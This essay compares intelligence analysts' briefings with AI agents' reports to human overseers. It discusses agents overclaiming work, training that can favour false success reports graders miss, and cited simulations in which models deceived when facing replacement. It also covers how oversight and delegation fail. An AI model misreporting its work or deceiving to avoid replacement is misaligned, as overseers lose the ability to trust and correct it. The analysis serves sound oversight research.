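# Where the comparison between intelligence analysts and AI agents reporting to humans breaks down

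## What is being compared when an AI agent is likened to an intelligence analyst?

An intelligence analyst is a government officer who assesses evidence, much of it secret, and reports a judgment to a decision-maker without recommending a policy. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps and then reports to a human. Both write for a reader who has less time and knows less about the subject, and both leave a decision to that reader. American intelligence officers have briefed presidents for more than sixty years and have written a good deal about how to do it, so their practice is a natural model for AI agents, though its usefulness depends on how similar the two situations are.

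### What an analyst does

Analysts start from raw reporting. *Intelligence and You* (Katz, 2018) gives the examples of an intercepted message about a terrorist plot, a report from a source in a foreign leader's inner circle, and satellite images of troops moving toward an ally's border. Each describes one moment in a changing situation. The analyst sifts many of these reports, adds knowledge from years of work on one country or armed group, and writes an answer to a policymaker's question, such as whether a partner's army can defeat an insurgency in the next two or three years and what that would mean for the United States.

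The people who need the answer are short of time. Many serve limited terms and arrive with little or no background in intelligence, according to *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an annotated guide by CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence to half a century of articles on the subject. Katz, who has worked in both intelligence and policy, describes a typical mid-level official who has cancelled more morning briefings than he has held and whose safe is too full of reading he hasn't opened.

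The extreme case is the President's Daily Brief, the classified digest that the intelligence agencies prepare for the president. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs a production day from around 1995. Staff met early in the morning to choose the next day's items, drafts reached the CIA's leadership by eight in the evening, editors worked through the night, and from about six the next morning briefers carried printed copies to their readers. Under George W. Bush, the brief was about a dozen pages long, with articles of one or two pages each. Treverton estimates that it takes half an hour of the president's day, and wonders whether the treasury secretary might have a better claim to that time.

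The document is only part of the briefing. Briefers stayed while the officials read, took questions, and went back to the agency for answers they didn't have. Officials in all three administrations that Treverton studied valued the briefers at least as much as the document.

The briefer may not tell the leader which policy to choose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which heads the US intelligence agencies, says the intelligence community "does not make policy recommendations." An analyst can write that a rebel group will probably survive an air campaign, but someone else decides whether to bomb. In practice the line is blurry and takes effort to maintain. Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, complained that George W. Bush was discussing policy with his intelligence briefers while his policy advisers were out of the room. When the White House later introduced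 longer sessions with expert analysts, it ended up scheduling them and opening them to cabinet members.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains the written rules for this work. Its five standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources of intelligence information, and in line with nine "tradecraft standards." Those nine govern how analysts build and present a finished product, including how they describe sources and express uncertainty. They let a reader who cannot redo the analysis see what a judgment is based on and where it might be weak. They also give reviewers common criteria, since every agency must evaluate its own products against the directive. An ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias and about politicization, the bending of intelligence judgments to fit a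 policy preference.

### An agent that stops to ask

Someone gives an AI agent a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands, and writes and tests code, perhaps for hours. The transcript is the full record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Then the agent reaches a step that it should not take alone, because the step is hard to undo or because its instructions reserve that choice for a person, so it stops and writes a report. The overseer is the human who reads the report and decides what happens next.

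A report of this kind can cover a great deal of work. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. For Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. The measurement is very noisy, but even the low end is most of a person's working day. The overseer may also lack expertise in the work. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026, asking, among other things, whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. The analysis offered only early signals on that question.

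A mathematical model of a cautious agent gives a precise way to see why it matters so much that the overseer understands the report. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that holds many candidate models of the world, each weighted by how well it fits the agent's observations so far. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, called β, which might be 95 percent. It then looks for the course of action whose worst result across those models is least bad. If every course has a worst case of zero, the agent defers to a mentor, who chooses the action. It may also defer when it estimates that the mentor would do clearly better.

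The safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as a catastrophe the designers failed to foresee. If the agent's set of models is rich enough to represent the event, it includes a model that matches reality exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. If β is high enough, the agent keeps consulting that model, so the worst case for causing the event is always zero reward, and the agent either does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), the agent will never be the first to cause the event. Here w is the weight the agent initially gave the true model, and c is a constant that depends on the event. The probability approaches 1 as β does.

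The event can still happen if the mentor picks the action that causes it, and the comparison with briefing depends on this exception to the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's argument that the catastrophe will probably never occur therefore also assumes that the mentor can be relied on to avoid it. This is a mild assumption in the mathematics, because the mentor's choice may depend on the entire history of actions and observations. But a hospital manager or a company director was not there for that history and knows it mostly from what the agent wrote down. If they misread the report, the caution that made the agent stop gives little protection.

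Cohen and Hutter raise a second difficulty about other schemes, in which a mentor watches an agent and steps in when something looks wrong. We might trust a mentor never to cause a certain disaster by accident, because causing it takes a complicated series of actions. But the same mentor may not recognize that series when the agent carries it out. An overseer who approves or rejects an agent's plan is more like this watching mentor than like a mentor who chooses an action from scratch.

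Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealization that no computer could run with a realistic set of models. They also prove that the agent's probability of deferring falls toward zero over time. If real agents also defer less over time, overseers will get fewer requests, and each will come after a longer stretch of work that the overseers did not follow.

### Four conditions and two gaps

A leader who acts on an analyst's page without checking it relies on four conditions:

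1. Analysts answer for their work with their careers.
2. Analysts share much background with the leaders they brief.
3. Analysts know only somewhat more than those leaders.
4. Analysts have no personal stake in the decision.

These conditions hold only roughly even among humans, and whether each one holds for an AI agent is an open question. Katz jokes that analysts and policymakers went to the same ten graduate schools, while Treverton writes that they often seem to belong to different "tribes," with different time horizons and a different sense of what might go wrong.

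The third condition combines two ways a briefer (whoever gives the report, human or AI) can know more than the reader. In an information gap, the briefer has seen evidence that the reader has not. In a capability gap, the briefer can follow or produce reasoning that the reader could not judge even with all the evidence.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates an information gap with a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab at an item on a top shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will bring the stack down, but the floor operator cannot see the readings. From experience, she puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. A safe grab gains her 430 points and a hazardous one loses her 840, so her expected gain is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Because this is positive, she would let the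 robot proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty and the robot can predict that it would change nothing, so it does not ask, and the stack falls. If the operator had understood a request for help to mean "there is a hazard," she would have stopped the grab.

In Tong's model, the robot and its operator want the same outcome. The harm arises only because the robot knows a fact that the operator doesn't, and one sentence telling her that fact would prevent the harm if she believed it.

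Tong gives a second version with the same payoffs, in which a coding agent works for a chief executive who has no technical training. The agent finds that a planned change to the login software will expose a race condition, a fault that shows up only when operations happen to overlap in time. The executive understands what it means if customers cannot log in, but she could have the code and the whole transcript in front of her and still not know whether the agent's diagnosis is right. More evidence closes an information gap, given time to read it, but it would not close this capability gap.

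The gap between analysts and leaders is mostly one of information. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would beat Violeta Chamorro. George H. W. Bush read the item and bet his briefer an ice cream cone that it was wrong. Chamorro won, and the briefer brought the ice cream the next day, as Robert Gates tells it in Treverton's history. Bush was an unusually strong reader because he had once run the CIA, and Bill Clinton and George W. Bush both took office with far less foreign policy experience. Still, a politician can argue with an election forecast. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said that decision-makers generally accept nearly all of the experts' facts, trust their interpretations a little less, and often treat their predictions as one opinion among others. This is a sensible way to handle an information gap, but it requires a reader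 who can form a rival opinion, and a reader facing a capability gap can't do that.

### Reporting on one's own work

Outside the four conditions, analysts and AI agents also differ in what they report on. An analyst usually reports on the outside world, so finding that a foreign army is badly trained doesn't reflect badly on the analyst. An AI agent often reports on its own work, such as which tests it ran, what it changed, and what it left unfinished. The system that may have made a mistake therefore also tells the overseer whether there was one. It can also overclaim, which means reporting work that its transcript shows it did not do.

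The contrast has exceptions. ODNI notes that US intelligence agencies also conduct covert action. An officer who reports on how such an operation is going is in much the same position as the AI agent, but the rules in Directive 203 are for analysis, not for reporting on operations.

### The hospital example

Suppose a hospital plans to move its patient records from old software to new. An AI agent has prepared the move by copying test records across, running the two systems side by side and logging every mismatch, and it now has 40 findings. It should not switch the whole hospital over on its own, because going back is slow and risky once nurses and doctors begin entering data in the new system. The overseer is a manager who knows the hospital well but is not a software engineer. She will read one page and then either approve the move or stop it.

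A page holds about 500 words. If the agent gave every finding equal room, each would get twelve words, so it has to merge or drop most of them. One finding might be that some patients' allergy notes did not arrive in the test copy. The manager will see the danger as soon as she reads it, so the only risk is that the agent leaves it off the page. Another might be that when two clinicians edit the same record in the same second, one of the edits can vanish. The agent has concluded from its timing tests that this will happen too rarely to matter, and the manager could read the entire transcript and still not know whether to accept that conclusion. The agent also decides which findings she sees, even though several of them may be faults in its own preparation.

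## Does the risk to their careers keep analysts honest, and does an AI agent face anything like it?

An analyst who bends a judgment to please a reader is taking a gamble. Call the gain from shading the report g: a warmer meeting, perhaps a better posting. With probability p someone finds out, and the analyst then loses future standing worth V, which is everything the career would still have brought beyond what the next-best job pays. Honesty pays when

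pV > g.

Economists explain some high wages the same way. A firm that pays above the going rate gives its workers something to lose if it catches them shirking.

Suppose the favor is worth $20,000 to the analyst and the rest of the career is worth $400,000. The analyst then gains by shading a report only if the chance of discovery is below 5 percent. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $40,000, which is more than the favor is worth, but at 3 percent it is only $12,000. An employer can make up for a lower chance of discovery by making the career more valuable, but only up to a point. If one shaded report in a thousand came to light, the career would have to be worth more than $20 million to deter the analyst.

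All this assumes that honest analysts keep their jobs. If a leader punishes an honest but unwelcome report with probability q, then honesty also carries an expected loss, qV, and the condition becomes (p − q)V > g. When q is larger than p, no career is valuable enough to keep the analyst honest, and a more valuable career weakens the incentive to be honest because the analyst has more to lose by telling the truth.

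### What a reputation rewards

In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) worked out how far concern for reputation can replace direct rewards. In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and nobody, including the manager, knows the talent exactly. Next year's wage equals what employers then expect the manager to produce, so extra effort this year raises it. Employers anticipate the extra effort and allow for it when judging talent, but the manager still can't ease off, because employers would read the weaker results as a lack of talent.

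The incentive fades as the record grows, since one more result hardly moves a settled opinion. It lasts only if talent itself drifts from year to year. In that case the reward for a little more effort settles at a fixed fraction of the efficient level:

β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ).

β is the weight the manager puts on next year relative to this year, and μ is the weight employers give their old opinion rather than the latest result. If β is 0.9 and luck varies about as much as talent drifts, μ is about 0.38 and the fraction is 85 percent. If the variance of luck is a hundred times larger, μ rises to about 0.905 and the fraction drops to 46 percent.

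Intelligence forecasts are closer to the noisy case, where a single miss is weak evidence about the analyst. A judgment about whether a regime will survive can take years to settle, and an honest 70 percent forecast fails three times in ten.

Holmström's employers at least see results. Often a boss never learns the right answer and can only compare the work with a personal opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this situation, and the economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own. An employee who can find out what the boss thinks will then put effort into finding that out and neglect the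 problem. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop performance pay altogether so that its workers stay honest.

*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can induce both effort and truthful reports, so yes men are not inevitable in theory. But an intelligence agency that promotes people on their supervisors' judgment has no such contract.

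Hanson also notes that the model implies bosses should hide their opinions until the employee has reported, yet real bosses with yes men usually announce them. He attributes this to the bosses' own bosses, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. National leaders even announce their opinions to the whole country.

*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) describes two Cold War cases in which analysts had a career incentive to go along with their superiors. In the early 1960s, military analysts covering Vietnam had orders to write "Headway Reports," which reported signs of progress and left out bad news. George Allen, an intelligence official at the time, understood this to imply that their career prospects depended on complying. Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of the Soviet strategic threat than other agencies did.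 The Air Force needed those estimates to justify more missiles and bombers, and it promoted analysts who complied.

### The Tren de Aragua assessment

A recent American case shows what can happen to an analyst who doesn't go along with what officials want. Curlee (2026), who recounts it in *What They Want to Hear*, was a career CIA analyst running intelligence programs at the National Security Council when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Within days, his adviser Stephen Miller asked whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The question's wording closely followed the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the administration wanted to use for deportations. Curlee sent the question to the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies.

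The council answered in late February that the government was not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act on March 15 anyway, and on March 20 The New York Times reported that the agencies' assessment contradicted him. Four days later Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025) reports that Kent conceded Venezuela might not have specifically directed the gang's activities, but argued that a link was "common sense." Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in the Times that on April 3 he asked for a rewrite and further analysis so that nobody could use the memo "against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or Trump).

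The final memo, dated April 7, kept the original conclusion. The government released it in May in response to an open records request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience.

Gabbard's office told AP that the two opposed Trump but gave no examples. It said she was working to "end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community." The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* recounts that Fox News linked Collins to Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director who had signed a letter casting doubt on the discovery of Hunter Biden's laptop. The administration has made the broader argument about politicization elsewhere. When the CIA retracted a set of older reports, its director, John Ratcliffe, said they fell short of the agency's standards of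 impartiality. Curlee, a severe critic of the administration, grants that Ratcliffe found real problems in the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference, including a rushed schedule.

Kent's request can also be read as innocent, as Emily Harding explains in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. A month had passed, and new information from interviews with detained migrants may have come in. The FBI found such interviews credible and thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members reach the United States, although it agreed with the main finding. The other agencies discounted the interviews because the migrants had reasons to incriminate Venezuela. Policymakers often ask analysts to look again, and Harding considers this healthy unless the request comes with pressure for a particular answer.

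The April 3 email is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation, because it gives protecting two officials as the reason for the rewrite. Gabbard's office called the Times's account "false and fabricated." The public record doesn't prove that the memo caused the dismissals, but other analysts' incentives depend on what they believe happened. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told AP that without evidence to justify the firings, the workforce could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

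Curlee compares the case with one of her own. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general used her laptop to delete a graph that showed attacks rising, because he was about to speak to the president. She printed the slides without it. She later became an intelligence briefer to a vice president, while Collins, who held firm, lost his job. In the inequality's terms, q was large for Collins, and p was close to zero for Curlee's slides.

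The leader also controls much of V. Almost any job in this field requires a security clearance, and Curlee reports that Gabbard revoked 37 of them in August 2025, so analysts can't escape the threat by leaving government. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), quoting The Atlantic, describes an annual CIA survey in which significantly more employees than before worried about political influence on analysis. The CIA has not published the results, and nobody outside the agency knows how many people responded.

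Pressure of this kind predates the current administration. The Intercept (2024) quotes John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, as saying that superiors in the Obama years told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of administration policy. They also left issues out of regular updates when the results might displease those above them.

### When leaders apply pressure

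Rovner argues that domestic politics explains why leaders risk a scandal to change assessments they could simply ignore. People assume that intelligence agencies know things nobody else knows, so the agencies' agreement helps win public support for a controversial policy, and their visible disagreement hurts it. Honest estimates are full of caveats that make them less useful for persuading the public, so a leader who has publicly committed to a contested policy has a strong incentive to get the caveats removed.

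Rovner compared pairs of cases: Lyndon Johnson's handling of two Vietnam estimates, the Nixon and Ford administrations on Soviet weapons, and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than close personal contact between analysts and leaders or the way agencies are organized.

The Tren de Aragua dates fit his account well. The assessment existed for almost a month before Kent asked for a new one. In that time, Trump based a public policy on the opposite claim and the press reported the contradiction. So q varies by subject. It is probably small for most of what analysts write and large for the few subjects where a leader's credibility is at stake, which are also the subjects where an honest briefing could change the most.

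Rovner notes in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* that analysts, too, sometimes bend findings to suit their own views. He says the finished analysis tends to show unrealistic confidence whichever side does this.

Curlee concludes that candor can't depend on courage alone. Analysts deliver bad news when the rules require it, when an ombudsman protects them, and when their careers are not at risk. The existing ombudsman works inside Gabbard's former office and reports to the same superiors who may be pressuring analysts. Curlee wants Congress to give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and to make it harder to revoke a clearance as punishment. These reforms are meant to lower q, but she doubts that any statute could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

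### Answering for procedure or for accuracy

Even without political pressure, an analyst's career depends only partly on being right. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a conclusion, from outcome accountability, where they are judged only on how it turned out.

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) argues that outside critics hold intelligence agencies accountable for outcomes in an unhelpful way, blaming them for failing to predict events that may have been unpredictable. Critics tell them never to miss a threat again after they miss one, and never to raise another false alarm after they raise one. According to the National Research Council's summary of the argument in *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), this pressure temporarily changes which mistake people try to avoid but does not make long-term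 forecasts more accurate.

Intelligence analysts often answer more for following procedures than for accuracy, on the assumption that good procedure leads to accuracy. A supervisor can check in an afternoon whether a paper describes its sources and states its uncertainty, but not whether the analyst moved a probability from 50 to 65 percent because the reader would like that better. Analysts are therefore much more likely to be caught breaking a rule than shading a judgment, so the risk to their careers does more to deter rule-breaking. Tetlock and Mellers want both parties to agree on transparent measures of accuracy, which would make shaded judgments easier to detect, but only over many forecasts.

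### What stands in for a career

An AI agent has no salary, pension or clearance to lose. The nearest equivalent to an analyst's career risk is training. A developer runs a model on many tasks, and a person, a program or another model scores each result. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common.

The inequality still applies, even to a model with no concern for its future, because it now describes which behavior training strengthens. Suppose a grader gives 7 points to a report that admits some work is unfinished. A report that falsely claims success gets 10 points if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a fraction p of false reports, they earn 10(1 − p) points on average, so training favors them when p is below 0.3. A developer can raise the penalty, but it applies only to the falsehoods the grader catches.

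Prendergast's problem also applies to AI training. A grader who can't check an answer can only compare it with an existing opinion, so training rewards agreement with that opinion. The boss in Prendergast's model could at least keep quiet until the employee had reported, but training on thousands of graded examples can teach a model the grader's preferences even if the grader never states them.

Timing is another difference. A misleading estimate can damage an analyst's career years later, when colleagues see what happened, but a training score reflects only what the grader saw at the time. The hospital's AI agent, for example, judged that simultaneous edits to a patient record would vanish too rarely to matter. If the hospital finds nine months after the move that they vanish every week, the discovery won't change any score the model has already received. The developer can use it to train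 a later version, or replace or withdraw the model, but none of this affects the copy that wrote the manager's page.

That copy finished its job and stopped running. Many other copies may have been working elsewhere at the same time, and a new copy usually starts with no memory of the hospital unless someone supplies notes. In Holmström's formula, a copy that gives no weight to anything after the current task has β = 0, so reputation gives it no incentive.

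Running many copies of a model does make it easier for overseers to detect dishonesty. If they catch one shaded report in a thousand, a human analyst who shades a few each year may never be caught. A model that shades one report in each of a thousand separate jobs has about a 63 percent chance of being caught at least once, assuming that the discoveries are independent. Discovery then hurts the reputation of the model and of the company that sells it. This gives the company a reason to train for honesty, but that is different from the agent having a reason to be honest while it writes.

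*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses evidence that giving an agent something to lose, such as its continued use, can backfire. In simulated workplaces, models from several developers misbehaved when they learned that they were about to be replaced or when their goals conflicted with their instructions. The threat of replacement gave them a motive to deceive. Because the situations were artificial, they show that this can happen but give little indication of how often it would in ordinary work.

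A simpler reason for caution is that some of the hospital agent's 40 findings may be its own mistakes, so an honest report can count against it. If the agent cared about staying in use and expected the manager to replace it after reading about those mistakes, it would be in Collins's position, with a q larger than p.

### What an agent gains by not fearing dismissal

Universities give professors tenure partly for this reason. According to the teaching site Living Economics, job security protects the flow of information but also shelters some people who do little work. An AI agent that places no value on its own future has stronger protection than tenure. Nobody can threaten its livelihood, so the penalty for an unwelcome answer, qV, disappears.

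An AI agent has no career to lose, so its expected loss from being caught in a lie, pV, is zero. That leaves only g, its gain from slanting a report. If g is zero, the agent needs no deterrent, but if it gains anything, the career mechanism can't deter it. Analysts usually have both something to gain and a career to lose, which is why moderate threats work on them.

A lack of fear doesn't stop pressure from above either. Gabbard had to remove Collins in public, and reporters noticed. A director who dislikes an AI agent's report can change the instructions and run it again until another copy gives a more convenient answer. Unless someone keeps the earlier reports, nobody will know they existed.

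### The dispute over agency economics

For decades, economists have modeled delegation as a principal hiring an agent who knows or does things the principal can't see. The agent can use this advantage to make extra gains, called agency rents. Hanson and several AI safety researchers have argued over whether this work should make people more or less worried about AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people might gradually lose control of the future as AI systems got better at pursuing measurable targets that only approximate what people want. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that nothing he knew of in the literature supports such an outcome. Delegation gets harder when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden, when results are noisier, when agents are harder to replace, and when they can coordinate more easily. Research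 has not shown that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. The models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the agents' rents are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with more capable advisers, and he thinks anyone who believes AI is different should have to show why.

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, replied to Hanson with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Richard III was the protector of Edward V of England and took his throne. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong points out that economists mostly study employees and contractors, who work under courts and other institutions that punish serious betrayal. Hanson's reassurance holds only if institutions can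 also detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

A commenter on Armstrong's post fairly objects that a list of deposed children proves little unless advisers depose children more often than they depose adult rulers. Armstrong doesn't make that comparison. Another commenter criticizes Hanson's side, pointing out that a model whose agents are all perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter.

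Settling the matter would take a body of models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and that barely exists. Researchers who looked for such models, and asked contract theorists for help, found two papers. Economists usually limit the reasoning of both sides equally or make the principal more capable, as when a firm exploits a customer's mistakes. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce any agreement between them. Results from one model often fail to carry over to another, so we can infer little about AI agents, in either direction, from the modest rents in the existing literature. A commenter on Hanson's post calls objections of this kind "generic excuses" for ignoring a literature, since any theory leaves some combination of assumptions unexplored. That would be a good answer if the unexplored case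 were a minor variation, but an agent more capable than its principal is the case in question here.

Hanson's list of what makes delegation hard is still useful, though for AI agents some of the factors make oversight easier and others make it harder. An overseer can easily replace one copy of an agent with another, but copies may also find it easy to coordinate, and longer tasks leave more of the work unobserved.

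Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful that economic tools will carry over, and they use a gold mine to illustrate the standard remedy. The owner can't see whether a miner works hard, and a miner on a fixed wage won't. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the owner can see how much gold comes out. The hospital manager would have to count the edits that vanish after the move, but she has to decide before any can be counted.

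## How much background do a briefer and a reader need to share?

A briefer can fit a briefing on one page only by leaving out almost everything. The reader already knows some of it, and some of it wouldn't affect her decision. The briefer has to guess what she knows and what would matter to her, and people guess better about readers whose background they share.

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call this background common ground, which is what two people both know and know that they both know. Because of the second part of the definition, if a leader has already heard that a foreign minister resigned but the briefer isn't sure the leader has heard, the briefer still has to include a line about it.

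The philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1970s that listeners expect speakers to follow a maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. When a mechanic returns a car and mentions only the brakes, the owner assumes that nothing else needs attention. A reader of a one-page briefing makes the same assumption about anything it omits.

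Suppose the hospital manager's page includes the line "all wards tested," but the tests skipped the maternity unit, which keeps its records in a separate database. If the hospital's head of IT wrote the line, it does no harm, because he and the manager agreed last month to move maternity in the spring. An AI agent might write the same line after finding the exclusion in a planning file. If the manager has never heard of the plan, she will take "all wards" to include maternity, and she may tell the midwives to start using the new system on Monday, when it has none of their patients' records.

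If k is the chance that the reader already knows a fact, and L is the loss if she decides without it, leaving the fact out has an expected cost of (1 − k)L. Say the confusion in maternity would cost $100,000. The head of IT is 99 percent sure that the manager remembers the meeting, so not mentioning it has an expected cost of $1,000. For an agent that can only guess that the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is $50,000, which it could have avoided by adding a dozen words.

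In conversation, people check the guess while they talk. Clark and Brennan describe how speakers look for a nod, a puzzled face or a question, and keep going until both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Speakers can therefore notice a misunderstanding within seconds, whereas a writer may never find out that a reader misunderstood.

### How analysts get to know their readers

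Analysts and leaders have built much of their common ground in person. In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, the CIA veteran Jack Davis recalls that the head of analysis at the CIA and the head of policy planning at the State Department, who knew each other from Harvard law school, commuted together for part of the 1950s. The briefing books for President Eisenhower's regular meetings also took account of intelligence estimates, which gave officials a reason to tell analysts what they needed.

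These arrangements did not last. Kennedy ran foreign policy less formally, and Ray Cline, who led CIA analysis in the 1960s, compared the change to switching from football, where analysts had a play in every huddle, to basketball, where the players never stop moving. In the early 1960s the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. Davis thinks the move added social as well as physical distance. Analysts can still spend a year or two in a policy office, doing its ordinary work and learning what it needs from intelligence.

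Leaders seldom volunteer this information. In *An Opportunity Unfulfilled* (1989), written when he was the CIA's deputy director, Gates reports a White House saying that the absence of criticism counts as praise. He once calculated for Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that Brzezinski's office sent the president many hundreds of pages of reading a week. When Brzezinski did send the CIA comments, in 1978, he complained that too many papers covered subjects of little concern to the government or gave broad overviews that didn't address a particular problem.

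The CIA gained a better source of feedback in 1981, when Ronald Reagan decided that his vice president, secretaries of state and defense, and national security adviser should all receive the President's Daily Brief. Mainly for security, senior CIA analysts delivered the copies in person and took them away again, which also let the CIA hear its most important readers' questions every day.

Even so, *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (Gates, 1987) described analysts and policymakers as "hugely ignorant" of each other's worlds. Gates wrote that CIA officers could explain in great detail how every country except the United States made its foreign policy. He had also heard that an assistant secretary stayed in the job for 21 months on average, so analysts often had to start again with someone they didn't know.

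### Kent, Gates and the right distance

Analysts have argued since the 1940s about how close they should be to their readers. Sherman Kent and Robert Gates disagreed less in their own writings than the usual summary suggests. In that summary, which Curlee gives, Kent wanted distance to protect objectivity and Gates warned that detached analysis goes unread.

Kent was a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for 15 years. In his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence*, he argued that analysts should not work for policy officials, because no amount of good administration would stop them from bending their findings to fit a boss's wishes. But he wanted them to seek constant guidance from those officials and considered too much distance a greater danger than too little. Gates cited this passage with approval in 1987, along with Kent's image of a medieval knight in so much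 armor that he is perfectly safe and completely useless.

Kent grew more cautious in the 1960s. According to Davis, he warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would become advocates and "begin to serve power rather than truth." Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and asked them to spell out what every assessment meant for American policy. Experienced analysts who took Davis's course in those years regularly cited Kent against Gates.

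Gates's position also resembles that of Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book in 1949. Kendall objected to treating the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which the analyst only has to read out. He thought it was more useful to tell leaders which factors would decide whether Charles de Gaulle came to power in France, and how outsiders could influence them, than to predict the date. To do this, an analyst has to know what actions the leader can take.

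Distance doesn't guarantee objectivity either. Gates recalls that when Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, said the Soviets were behind international terrorism, analysts set out to prove him wrong. Their early drafts left out extensive, well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups and their sponsors.

Kent returned to the subject in lectures after he retired. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) reconstructs them from handwritten notes. By then, Kent thought the right distance between analysts and policymakers depended on the task. Warnings often failed because the two sides were too far apart. An official might not read a warning, might not believe it, or might believe it and do nothing. Analysts tended to warn too often because they feared missing a threat, and officials knew this and discounted their warnings.

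Estimates of an adversary's intentions could fail for the opposite reason. In September 1962, when the Soviet Union was already putting offensive weapons in Cuba, the intelligence agencies judged that it probably would not, partly because it had never stationed such weapons outside its own borders. Kent later asked the government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had thought at the time, and all four had believed the estimate. Analysts and readers had the same picture of Soviet behavior, so the estimate was easy to accept and nobody was well placed to correct it. The one prominent doubter, CIA director John McCone, could offer only his intuition.

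These cases suggest that a briefer should work closely with the reader to understand the reader's questions and options, but reach the answers independently. But a leader who explains the question often reveals the preferred answer too. Gates was confident that the head of intelligence would protect an unwelcome estimate from officials who wanted to change it. In the Tren de Aragua case, however, the pressure came from the head of intelligence's own office.

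### What an AI agent knows about its reader

An AI agent has learned from a huge amount of human writing and may know the leader's field better than a human briefer would. The hospital's agent has probably absorbed more about drug names, privacy law and record-keeping than the manager has. It could also easily describe how the United States makes foreign policy, which is the knowledge Gates found missing at the CIA.

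This gives the agent and the manager a lot of shared knowledge but much less common ground, since neither can be sure what the other knows. The manager has worked with the head of IT for years and can tell which subjects he is weak on, but an AI agent writes equally fluently about what it has checked and what it has assumed. The agent can also pick up the same mistaken beliefs as its reader by learning from the same books, as happened to the analysts and the Soviet experts in 1962.

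The agent most obviously lacks local knowledge that nobody has written down. It concluded from timing tests that two clinicians would rarely edit the same record in the same second. But perhaps at seven every morning the outgoing and incoming nurses stand at each bed and update the patient's record together on two tablets. The manager has seen this hundreds of times. She can't judge the timing analysis, but she could correct the assumption behind it if the agent told her that the tests spread the edits evenly over the day. If the agent leaves the assumption out because it seems too minor, it loses the only contribution she could have made.

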